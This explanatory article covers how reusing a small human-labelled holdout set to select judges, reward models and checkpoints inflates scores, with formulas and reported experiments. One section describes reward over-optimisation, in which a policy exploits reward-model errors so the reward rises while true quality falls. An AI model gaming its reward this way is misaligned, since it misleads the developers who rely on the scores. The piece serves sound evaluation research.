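# Overfitting to a Reused Human-Labelled Holdout Set in Iterative Reward Training

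## What a human-labelled holdout set does in iterative reward training

Overfitting to a reused human-labelled holdout set is a measurement error in language model training. Developers test successive versions of a system on the same small set of human-labelled items and use the results to decide what to build next. The versions they keep are partly those that happen to suit these items, so the score overstates how well the system would do on new ones.

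In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to earn more. Rules can supply the reward when a program must pass tests, but for essays or open conversations developers need a second model. That second model makes mistakes, so developers usually use human labels to check whether it still tracks what people want. Most direct measurements of overfitting to such labels come from related work (tuning of grading prompts, prompt optimisation, public benchmarks), so conclusions about full training runs rest partly on extrapolation.

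### One pass through the training loop

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that text generation fits the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem except that it lacks a built-in reward. The state is the text so far, and each action appends a word or word fragment. Text generation has no equivalent of winning a game, so developers have to construct the reward from data.

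Human labels usually begin as comparisons. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of chat models, describes how an annotator wrote a prompt, read two responses sampled from two variants of the model, and marked which was better and by how much. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches.

The comparisons then train a reward model, a model that learns from human preferences to give any response a score. Its usual statistical basis, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which ties the probability of a human choice to the difference between two scores:

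P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. A one-point lead for A corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

Many developers now use a judge instead of a reward model, or alongside one. A judge is a language model that grades responses following written instructions, which developers edit until its grades match human grades. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe both reward models and judges as transferring human judgement from individual responses into a reusable evaluator. People no longer grade each response, and the evaluator's errors affect all of them.

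Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is a language model. The policy writes responses, the reward model or judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely, with a penalty for moving the policy too far from its starting point. Developers save copies of the policy during training, called checkpoints, and compare them. Then they change something, such as the preference data, the judge's instructions or a training setting, and repeat the process. Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models this way, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new preference annotations.

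### Where the human-labelled set comes in

A human-labelled set is a collection of prompts and responses with human verdicts, such as which of two responses is better. Developers call it a holdout set when they keep it out of training and use it to estimate performance on new data.

The reward cannot show whether the judge is right. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) tracked the judge's reward on prompts outside the training data and found that it rose along with the training reward. This is evidence that the gains extend beyond the training prompts, but not that the judge is right. The paper had no measurements of human agreement and does not treat the judge's reliability as settled. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a high reward-model score is not enough and that a finished system needs held-out human judgements.

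These sets are often small. For *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), one author labelled 48 claim-citation pairs to check the judges behind the reward. In *$R^3$* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for robots, three annotators scored 100 prompt-response pairs. Meta held out far more for Llama 2, with 1,000 examples from every batch of comparisons.

A human-labelled holdout set can be used for selection or for auditing. Developers use a selection set to choose between candidates, which may be judge prompts, reward models, checkpoints or settings. They never use an audit set for choosing, and they open it rarely, to measure the true state of the system. *TAG* (2026), a framework for generating documents and other artefacts, separates the two uses when it tunes a judge. It uses 60% of the expert labels to guide edits to the prompt, a 20% validation part to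 pick the best version, and a 20% test part for the final estimate of agreement with the expert. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to generate web pages for learning, separates them less clearly. It reports agreement with human ratings on 128 pages as verification of its reward, but its developers also used the same measure to choose among candidate judge prompts.

### Why the first reading is trustworthy

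Suppose a developer finishes a judge, tests it on 500 labelled items that played no part in building it, and finds that it agrees with the human verdict on 350 of them. This 70% is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would agree with humans on other items of the same kind. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this is because the predictor is independent of the holdout set. The items could not have influenced the developer's choice of judge, so chance is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

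Independence also lets the developer say how far off the estimate may be. For items scored 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, as

standard error = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed agreement rate and n the number of items. With p = 0.7 and n = 500 this is sqrt(0.21 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 74%. Halving the error takes four times as many labels. On 48 items with 80% agreement, the size of the citation check above, the standard error is close to 6 points.

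The standard error formula assumes that the items are independent draws, which may not hold for preference data. If the 500 items are 100 prompts with five response pairs each, and the judge tends to be right or wrong on all of a prompt's pairs together, the set holds less information than 500 independent items would. If the judge is always right or wrong on all five together, the set is equivalent to 100 items, and the standard error grows from 2 points to 4.6. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that assumed independent questions.

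The other refinement helps the developer. Two candidates scored on the same items share the same easy and hard cases, so the difference between them is less noisy than two separate scores would imply. If one judge scores 70% and another 72% on the 500 items, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points when the scores are treated as separate measurements. If the item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 2 points. The two-point lead is still only one standard error, so chance could easily produce it, and it is weak evidence for keeping the second judge.

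All of this holds for a candidate judge developed independently of the holdout set. Once a developer has seen how one judge scored on the set and builds the next in response, the new judge is no longer independent of the items. After a hundred such steps, the formula still gives 2 points, but it no longer describes the error.

### How often a project consults the set

A look occurs each time a candidate is scored on a human-labelled set and a person or program sees the result. Developers look when choosing a judge prompt. *AutoRefine* (2026), which tunes judges of computer code, runs up to five rounds of edits and uses a separate validation split to decide which prompt to keep. Developers also look when choosing the reward. *Thomson* (2026) describes screening candidate judges before reinforcement learning starts, to test whether differences in a judge's scores match differences in quality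 that domain experts see. Other looks help developers decide which checkpoint to keep, when to stop a run, and which hyperparameters to use (settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not adjust).

Developers can test reward models or judges on the same stored responses repeatedly without collecting new labels, because the old human verdicts remain valid for each comparison. But a new checkpoint writes new responses, which have no human verdicts, so developers need either fresh labels or a judge to replace the human raters. In *What should post-training optimize?* (2026), for example, a reward model scores the current checkpoint every 25 training steps on 128 fixed prompts, which the researchers kept separate from the prompts for their final results. When a project does the same with human reference answers or a judge fitted to human labels, the labelled set also influences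 the checkpoints.

The following count uses invented figures for illustration. It assumes a project with five iterations that uses the same 500 items for every choice.

| Decision | Candidates per iteration | Looks over five iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Which judge prompt | 10 revisions | 50 |
| Which reward model | 4 mixtures of training data | 20 |
| Which hyperparameters, which checkpoint, when to stop | 3 settings with 6 checkpoints each | 90 |
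| Total | 32 | 160 |

The allowance for judge prompts is reasonable. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers and an AI agent revised a single judge prompt about 50 times against 120 human reviews, though that judge screened training text rather than supplying a reward.

Choosing the top scorer from a long list inflates its score even if the developer drew up the list in advance, an effect known as the winner's curse. The looks in the table also involve adaptive reuse, which means scoring new candidates on a set whose earlier results helped shape them. Here, results from the first iteration helped shape the candidates in the second.

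### Leakage, adaptive reuse and changing responses

A holdout score can mislead for reasons that have nothing to do with reuse, and the remedies differ.

Leakage means that the items or their answers have reached the system by a route other than the score. Suppose 50 of the 500 items were also in a reward model's training data, and the model answers them all correctly from memory. If its real accuracy is 68%, it will score 71.2% on the set, even on the first evaluation. Developers guard against this by removing duplicates. *PragReST* (2026) discards any item in its checkpoint-selection set whose context and question also appear in the training data, and *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) does the same for its preference test.

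Some leaks survive that treatment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test when they could read files left over from earlier evaluations, but 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes a subtler leak, in which a strong model wrote the control code around a weaker one. The weaker model then scored almost perfectly on a well-known benchmark, even on types of task that the researchers had withheld. They suggest that the stronger model may have learned about the benchmark during its own training.

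A holdout set also misleads when the policy's responses change. Even if its labels are sound and have not been overused, they describe responses that the policy no longer writes. Formally, Liu and colleagues state that if a reward model learned from prompts and responses with distribution P0, and the optimised policy produces a different distribution, good accuracy under P0 does not guarantee good accuracy under the new one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that, where the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited data from the first policy leaves it wrong for later ones. Meta collected labels for Llama 2 in weekly batches to address the same problem, since each new version needed comparisons between its own responses.

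The damage does not always occur. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, measured on 25,600 of the policy's own answers. The run was short and used a small model on questions with an answer key.

Adaptive reuse, the subject here, requires neither of these faults. No item enters the training data, and the responses can stay of the same kind throughout. Information about the set spreads only through scores and the decisions that people or programs base on them. The resulting error, called inflation, is a candidate's score on the reused set minus its expected score on fresh items of the same kind. A set that has merely gone out of date may show no inflation, because its score is still correct for a population that is no longer relevant. Testing on fresh labelled samples can distinguish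 these causes.

### Over-optimisation of the reward

Reward over-optimisation is the better-known failure of this training loop, and it is easy to confuse with overfitting to the holdout set. It occurs when the policy exploits errors in the reward model, so the reward keeps rising while real quality levels off or falls. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because the policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

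*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports training in which a judge scored responses against a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the reward and a separate "gold" score rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the reward rose to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

A sound human-labelled set is meant to catch the policy's over-optimisation of the reward. Adaptive reuse makes the set itself unreliable, so it can hide that over-optimisation. The policy is also under stronger pressure, because it adjusts to the reward at every one of thousands of training steps, whereas the labelled set influences the system only through the choices developers make after each look at the results.

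*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied how over-optimisation changes when developers repeat the whole loop of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each of four iterations, the current policy answered prompts, the reward model received new preference labels, and the policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. With a single iteration, the policy's true score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. The gap between the reward and the true score narrowed with each iteration, most of all when the reward model trained on the preference data from every iteration so far and the policy restarted each time from its original state. Gains shrank after the third iteration, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

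The "human" labels in this study are simulated by a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which is far larger than the 70-million- and 160-million-parameter reward models that the policy trained against. The true score can therefore be measured at any time, without the scarcity of labels that leads to reuse. Wolf and colleagues scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, or 80 times over four iterations. Human annotators would have had to make 160,000 judgements for a single run. A project that can afford only a few hundred judgements reuses the labels it already has.

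## How choosing the best score inflates it

When a team scores several candidates on the same labelled set and keeps the one with the highest score, that score can overstate the candidate's quality, even if nobody misuses the set and no result feeds back into training. Each score is the candidate's true quality plus a chance error. The top score tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky on these items, and the luck does not carry over to new ones.

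*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where a planner estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest favours estimates that are too high. In the paper's example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

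*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that comparing several prompts on one labelled set and keeping the best also biases that prompt's score upwards, even though no model is trained. A developer who picks the best of ten judge prompts this way has the same problem.

### Calculating the inflation

Suppose k candidates all agree with human verdicts at the same true rate p, and a developer scores each of them on n items. With a few hundred items, the score of candidate i is approximately

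score_i = p + σ Z_i

Here σ = sqrt(p(1 − p) / n) is the standard error from the previous section, and Z_i is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since p and σ are the same for all candidates, the highest score goes to the candidate with the largest Z. Its expected value is

E[highest score] = p + σ κ_k, where κ_k = E[max(Z_1, ..., Z_k)]

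On fresh items the winner would score p on average, so its expected inflation is σ κ_k, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score and κ_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

The factor κ_k depends only on the number of candidates. If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all k draws do is Φ(x)^k. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the maximum, and averaging x over that distribution gives

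κ_k = ∫ x · k · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. This is a special case of the integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). It has no simple solution for general k, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* has a table of numerical values. The factor is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 2.16 for 40. A common shortcut, sqrt(2 ln k), is too high for numbers this small. It gives 1.67 for four candidates and 2.72 for 40.

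Suppose a reward model has 40 saved checkpoints, each of which would agree with human verdicts on 70% of new items. The developer scores them all on the same 500 labelled items, and for now we treat their errors as independent. The noise in each score is 2.05 percentage points, as it was for the single judge in the previous section. Multiplying this by 2.16 gives an inflation of 4.4 points, so the highest-scoring checkpoint appears to agree with people about 74.4% of the time.

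The usual error bar does not reveal the problem. A 95% confidence interval around 74.4% runs from about 70.6% to 78.2%, which excludes the true value. If the developer had measured an earlier model at 70%, the chosen checkpoint would look like a clear improvement, even though all 40 checkpoints are exactly as good as the earlier model.

The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of candidates and items, with true agreement of 70% and independent errors throughout.

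| Equally good candidates | Inflation with 100 items | Inflation with 500 items | Inflation with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 4.7 points | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 9.9 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 160 | 12.2 points | 5.5 points | 2.7 points |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, rising by about 70% from 10 candidates to 160. Most of it comes from the first few, and choosing among only four candidates on 100 items already adds nearly five points. For a developer with 40 candidates and 500 items, cutting the list to four reduces inflation about as much as collecting 1,500 more labels.

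Repeating the whole exercise would not expose the error either. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) studies independent teams that each collect new data, search through many unbiased estimates and report the largest. In one example, the true value is 0, each team has 100 observations and 2,981 candidates, and the reported value averages about 0.35. The reported values have a standard deviation of 0.033, compared with 0.100 for a single estimate fixed in advance. Two teams would therefore agree closely on a wrong number, even though the chance that they chose the same candidate is 1 in 2,981. Scoring the chosen candidate on fresh data removes the bias, because the luck that decided the choice does not affect the new score.

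### Why similar candidates inflate less

The 40 checkpoints come from one training run and answer the same items, so their errors are correlated. Error they all share cannot help one checkpoint beat another.

To see the effect, split each candidate's error into a shared part and a part of its own. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then

Z_i = sqrt(ρ) · C + sqrt(1 − ρ) · E_i

where C is the same for all candidates and the E_i are independent. C averages zero, and it has no influence on which candidate wins. The selection therefore works only on the E_i, and the inflation becomes

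inflation = σ · sqrt(1 − ρ) · κ_k

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) proves the same factor, sqrt(1 − ρ), for equally correlated estimates. At a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.45, which reduces the inflation for the 40 checkpoints from 4.4 points to about 2. Three or four independent candidates would produce the same inflation.

A developer can estimate the correlation between two checkpoints from their stored item results. If both have 70% agreement with the human labels, a correlation of 0.8 means that exactly one is right on about 42 of the 500 items, compared with 210 if their errors were independent. Biau proves a more general version of the equal-correlation result, in which the correlations can differ. The inflation then depends on how many distinguishable candidates the search contains, and adding near-copies of a candidate raises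 it very little.

Measurements on real systems show the same effect. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested eight configurations of a 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in prompting and in how randomly the model chose its words. They repeatedly drew 64 items from a knowledge test and picked the top scorer. The winner's score was 3.1 points too high on average when all eight configurations answered the same 64 items, and 18.9 points too high when each answered eight items of its own. Much of the difference comes from having fewer items per candidate, but the loss of shared errors also matters. For the same labelling budget, scoring every candidate on the same items is much better.

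In the same experiments, the measured inflation was typically about 60% of what the normal approximation predicted with a total budget of 16 items, and 96% with 1,024 items. The approximation was worst for candidates that were nearly always right, because a score close to 100% has little room to err upwards. Without assuming normal errors, Viakhirev and colleagues prove an upper bound on the inflation for any unbiased scores whose errors are not negatively correlated, but it is very loose, at 12.6 points for the 40 checkpoints.

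In a second case, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own software for finding machine-learning models automatically (*Winning by Peeking*). For each task, the software had scored several dozen candidates on the test data and reported the best. This inflated accuracy by only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what the sqrt(2 ln k) shortcut gives for independent errors. Part of that gap arises because the shortcut overestimates the inflation, but most of it arises because the candidates were scored on the same test items, so their errors were not independent. Even inflation this small can decide close comparisons, and selecting on the test data accounted for 4.8 percentage points of the software's win rate against its competitors.

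### When the candidates really differ

Choosing the best of forty checkpoints inflates its score most when all forty are equally good. If one candidate is ten points better than the rest, it will usually win whether or not it is lucky, and its score will be nearly unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection bias in randomised experiments, found that the bias was largest with small samples, noisy measurements and near-ties, and that it shrank as the true gap grew. Smith and Winkler reported the same pattern in a 2007 correction to their original paper. Inflation will therefore probably matter more late in a project, when developers are choosing between refinements worth a point or less.

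Checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning seem to be close to this bad case. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, examined 75 training runs in which a language model learned from worked examples, with between 10 and 31 checkpoints per run. They chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the test items, then scored it on both halves. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so almost all of the apparent benefit of picking the best checkpoint was luck.

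These runs used supervised fine-tuning and questions with known answers, so they do not show how much the checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run would differ. Checkpoints can differ widely when the policy over-optimises its reward, as in the medical training run described in the previous section. Choosing a checkpoint is then worthwhile, and the chosen checkpoint's score is less inflated.

### A model of keep-if-better loops

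So far the developer has chosen once from a fixed list, but in practice the winner usually becomes the starting point for the next batch of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies programs that run this loop automatically. The program keeps a current version, called the incumbent. In each generation, a language model proposes several changed versions, the program scores them on a selection set, and the best one replaces the incumbent if it scores higher.

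What matters in such a loop is the measured gain, a candidate's score minus the incumbent's score on the same items. Hu and Tang write it as

measured gain = true gain + c + η

The error c comes from the incumbent. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these items, every candidate in the batch looks better by the same amount. As with the correlated checkpoints, c doesn't affect which candidate scores highest, but it does affect whether that candidate scores above the incumbent. The error η is specific to each candidate. True gains vary between candidates around an average μ with standard deviation s.

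The best candidate's lead over the average of its batch is partly real and partly luck. If e is the standard deviation of η, the real share is

h = s² / (s² + e²)

and the rest of the lead should disappear on new items. The winner's measured gain therefore exceeds its true gain, on average, by

(1 − h) · sqrt(s² + e²) · κ_K

where K is the number of candidates in the batch. This assumes a fresh selection set, on which c averages zero. If all candidates are equally good, s and h are zero and the expression reduces to e · κ_K, the same formula as for the checkpoints.

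More of the winner's lead is real when the set is larger. Suppose, using illustrative numbers in the range that Hu and Tang observed, that four candidates have true gains that differ by about 2 points (s = 2), and that the candidate-specific error is 5.6 points with 16 items. The winner then leads its batch by 6.1 points on average, of which 0.7 are real. With 256 items, the error falls to 1.4 points and the winner leads by 2.5 points, of which 1.7 are real.

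The formula describes the best candidate before the program decides whether to accept it, and acceptance adds a further bias when most proposals are harmful. For example, a single candidate might have a true effect of −5 points, measured with a standard error of 5 points. Its measured gain is correct on average, but the program accepts it only if chance raises the measurement by more than 5 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or 7.6 points, so the average recorded gain is 2.6 points even though the system has become 5 points worse.

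Harmful rewrites were common in Hu and Tang's experiments. In some loops, they also scored every proposed rewrite on 600 items that the program never used for selection. The first rewrite of a very short instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

They used the same data to test the formula for h. They split the held-out items, chose each batch's winner on one part and measured its lead on the other. With 16 selection items, the lead on the other part was between 1% and 51% of the lead on the selection items, depending on the setting. The normal model's prediction of this ratio was off by 0.064 on average, or by 0.034 when they replaced the assumed normal spread of true gains with the observed spread. Because the model used held-out results,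 the test is better evidence for the explanation than for a developer's ability to make the same forecast without those results.

### Inflation over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down the design and hypotheses of their main study before starting any runs. They used two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available family of language models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In each run, a model rewrote its own instructions for one of three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77), or solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Every run started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." and continued for 20 generations of four rewrites.

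The program used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items throughout a run. Hu and Tang repeated each condition with eight random seeds and measured true accuracy on 600 new held-out items. Before writing each batch, the model saw examples of its mistakes from a separate pool, so the selection set could influence the instructions only through the choice of which rewrite to keep.

The table gives the inflation of the final instruction and its real gain over the starting instruction, in percentage points averaged over the eight seeds.

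| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also had the clearest false improvement. With 16 items, its score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points over the run, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

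A larger set sometimes led to better instructions as well as less inflated scores. On TREC, moving from 16 to 256 items added 10.5 points of real accuracy for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K the difference was 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, but over whole runs these did not beat keeping any rewrite that scored better.

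How far these numbers apply to reward training depends on what a project is choosing. The candidates in this study were prompts graded by fixed rules, such as whether the answer matched a label. The closest counterpart is tuning a judge prompt against stored human verdicts, since the judge prompt is also an instruction and agreement with a stored verdict is also a fixed rule. Choosing a policy checkpoint is less similar, because a checkpoint writes new responses that can vary between attempts, and different people may grade the same response differently. Hu and Tang expect random variation in a candidate's outputs to increase the winner's curse where that variation is specific to the candidate, but they did not test this. The 16-item condition is also smaller than most human-labelled sets. The results for 64 and 256 items are closer to the sets of 48 to 128 items described earlier.

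Hu and Tang found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, so the age of the earlier models does not explain it. This time they started from an instruction that was already competent. Over eight seeds with 16 items, the measured gain exceeded the real one by 16.3 points on TREC and 11.5 on Banking77. With 256 items, the excess was about 1.5 points on both. They added four of the eight seeds after seeing the first results, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

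### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang tested two ready-made tools that developers use for this kind of search. GEPA repeatedly rewrites an instruction after examining its failures on small batches of training items, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions and then searches it, using earlier scores to decide which instruction to try next. Both reuse their validation set throughout a run. Qwen3.5-4B performed the tasks, and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the instructions. Hu and Tang ran each condition with five seeds.

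The table compares the gain on the validation set with the gain on the 600 held-out items. The GEPA figures are for runs with an equal budget of 2,250 scored answers.

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Gain on validation set | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
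| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 validation items, GEPA's validation results were too high by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets, so these results do not call them into question, but they do show that the validation score is a poor guide to progress during a run. When GEPA started from a strong instruction, the 16-item validation set showed a gain of 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

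A small validation set did not make GEPA's final instructions detectably worse. Scoring a candidate on 16 items takes less computation than scoring it on 256, so with the same budget the 16-item runs built up an average of 91 candidate programs, against 9 for the 256-item runs. The extra search may have made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 searched nearly the same list of instructions with either set, and on TREC the larger set doubled its real gain. A developer who mainly wants a better prompt may therefore do well with a small set and a wide search, but will need other labelled items to measure how good the prompt is.

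The selection formula fits MIPROv2 better than GEPA. For MIPROv2 on Banking77 with 16 items, it gives an overstatement of 7.7 points, and the observed overstatement was 6.6. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the calculated value. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA also selects on the validation set while building its pool of candidates. The formula covers only a single choice from a list, so it leaves out the effect of luck in those earlier selections.

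### Lock-in

Reusing the selection set also changes the standard that later candidates have to meet. Suppose that, partly by luck, the incumbent scores 10 points above its true accuracy on the selection set. A new candidate that is really 4 points better, but has average luck on the same items, will score 6 points lower, and the program will reject it. Few later candidates can beat the lucky incumbent's score, even if some of them are better. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

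If lock-in occurs, later acceptances should be less biased than acceptances on fresh items, because a candidate needs a real advantage as well as luck to beat an inflated score. The data fit this. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation were too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with 9.0 in the model. Later changes had to beat an incumbent that had already won on the same items, and their measured gains were too high by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items. The pattern was similar with 64 and 256 items.

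Lock-in slows the growth of inflation but doesn't stop it, because each candidate accepted on an overstated score adds to the incumbent's total inflation. In the 16-item runs, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 points in generations 4 to 10, and 13.6 points after that.

Hu and Tang could not establish whether lock-in makes the program reject real improvements. In the loops where they scored every candidate on held-out items, the share that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the program was rejecting good candidates. But nearly all of those late candidates were better by less than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may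 not have been real improvements. The share that beat the incumbent by more than 1.8 points on the held-out items fell from 32% to 2.3%, about as steeply as the share that beat it on the selection set.

The experiments also did not isolate the cause. New candidates are rewrites of the incumbent, so they may share some of the chance error that raised its score on the selection items. The more of this error they share, the easier it is for them to beat its score, and Hu and Tang did not measure how much error they shared.

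One experiment on TREC used a new 64-item selection set for every generation, so that new candidates didn't have to beat an incumbent's inflated score. Over three runs, the program accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the set was reused, and a larger share of the accepted changes were harmful. The final real gain was also smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. An inflated incumbent score may protect the system from bad changes when most proposals are harmful. But the comparison had only three seeds, and the runs with fresh items had fewer valid candidates in each generation.

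## How feedback from the set shapes the next candidate

The winner's curse grows only slowly with the number of candidates if the developer chose them all before seeing any scores. It can grow much faster when earlier scores shape later candidates. Computer scientists have studied this problem since 2014 under the name adaptive data analysis.

### Looks as statistical queries

The theory treats each look at the set as a statistical query, which is a request for the average of a function that gives every item a value between 0 and 1. To measure a judge's agreement with people, the function gives an item 1 if the judge picks the response the human picked and 0 otherwise, so the average over 500 items is the agreement rate. Another function might give 1 to each item where the annotator preferred the longer response. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in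 Adaptive Data Analysis*, chose this form because it covers most of what people compute from data, including correlations and the error rate of any predictive model.

The analyst chooses the queries, and may be a developer, a team or an automatic optimiser. The mechanism holds the labels and answers the queries. In most projects it is a short script that computes the plain average over the labelled items. An answer is accurate if it is close to the average over all items of that kind, including unlabelled ones.

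A round of adaptivity is a batch of looks that the analyst chooses before seeing any of their results. A second round starts when those results influence the choice of further looks. In *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) count the rounds in a program as the longest chain of queries in which each one depends on the result of the previous one, and they built a tool that estimates this length from the program's code. A project with 160 looks could therefore have five rounds or 160.

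### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about a task can get a high score on a reused test set. They had machine-learning competitions in mind, but the attack also works on a set of n preference labels, each recording whether a person preferred response A or response B. The attacker does the following:

1. Write k judges that choose between A and B at random. A judge might turn the text of the two responses into a scrambled number and choose A if the number is even.
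2. Score all k judges on the labelled set.
3. Reverse every judge that scored below 50%, so that it chooses B where it used to choose A.
4. Combine the k judges into one, which goes with the majority of their votes.

Chance spreads the k scores around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2·sqrt(n)), which is 1.6 points for 1,000 items. After the reversals every judge scores at least 50%. The average lead over 50% is the mean absolute value of a normal variable with that standard deviation:

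average lead = sqrt(2/π) · 1/(2·sqrt(n)) = 1/sqrt(2πn)

For 1,000 items this is only 1.26 points, but the majority vote adds up the small leads. Take one item from the set, and count each vote for the human's choice as +1 and each vote against it as −1. The expected total is k times twice the average lead, or k · sqrt(2/(πn)), and the standard deviation of the total is about sqrt(k). The combined judge is right when the total is positive. Its expected score on the reused set is therefore

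expected score = Φ(sqrt(2k / (πn)))

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the previous section. With 1,000 items and 200 judges, this is Φ(0.357), or about 64%. On new items the votes are still coin tosses, so the true accuracy is 50%.

The table compares the attack with simply picking the highest-scoring random judge, using 1,000 labelled items.

| Random judges scored | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
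|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 50 | 53.6% | 57.1% | 50% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 63.9% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

Scoring the combined judge takes one more look, in a second round because the attacker built the judge from the earlier results. While k is much smaller than n, the attack inflates the score by about 0.32 · sqrt(k/n), so four times as many looks double the inflation.

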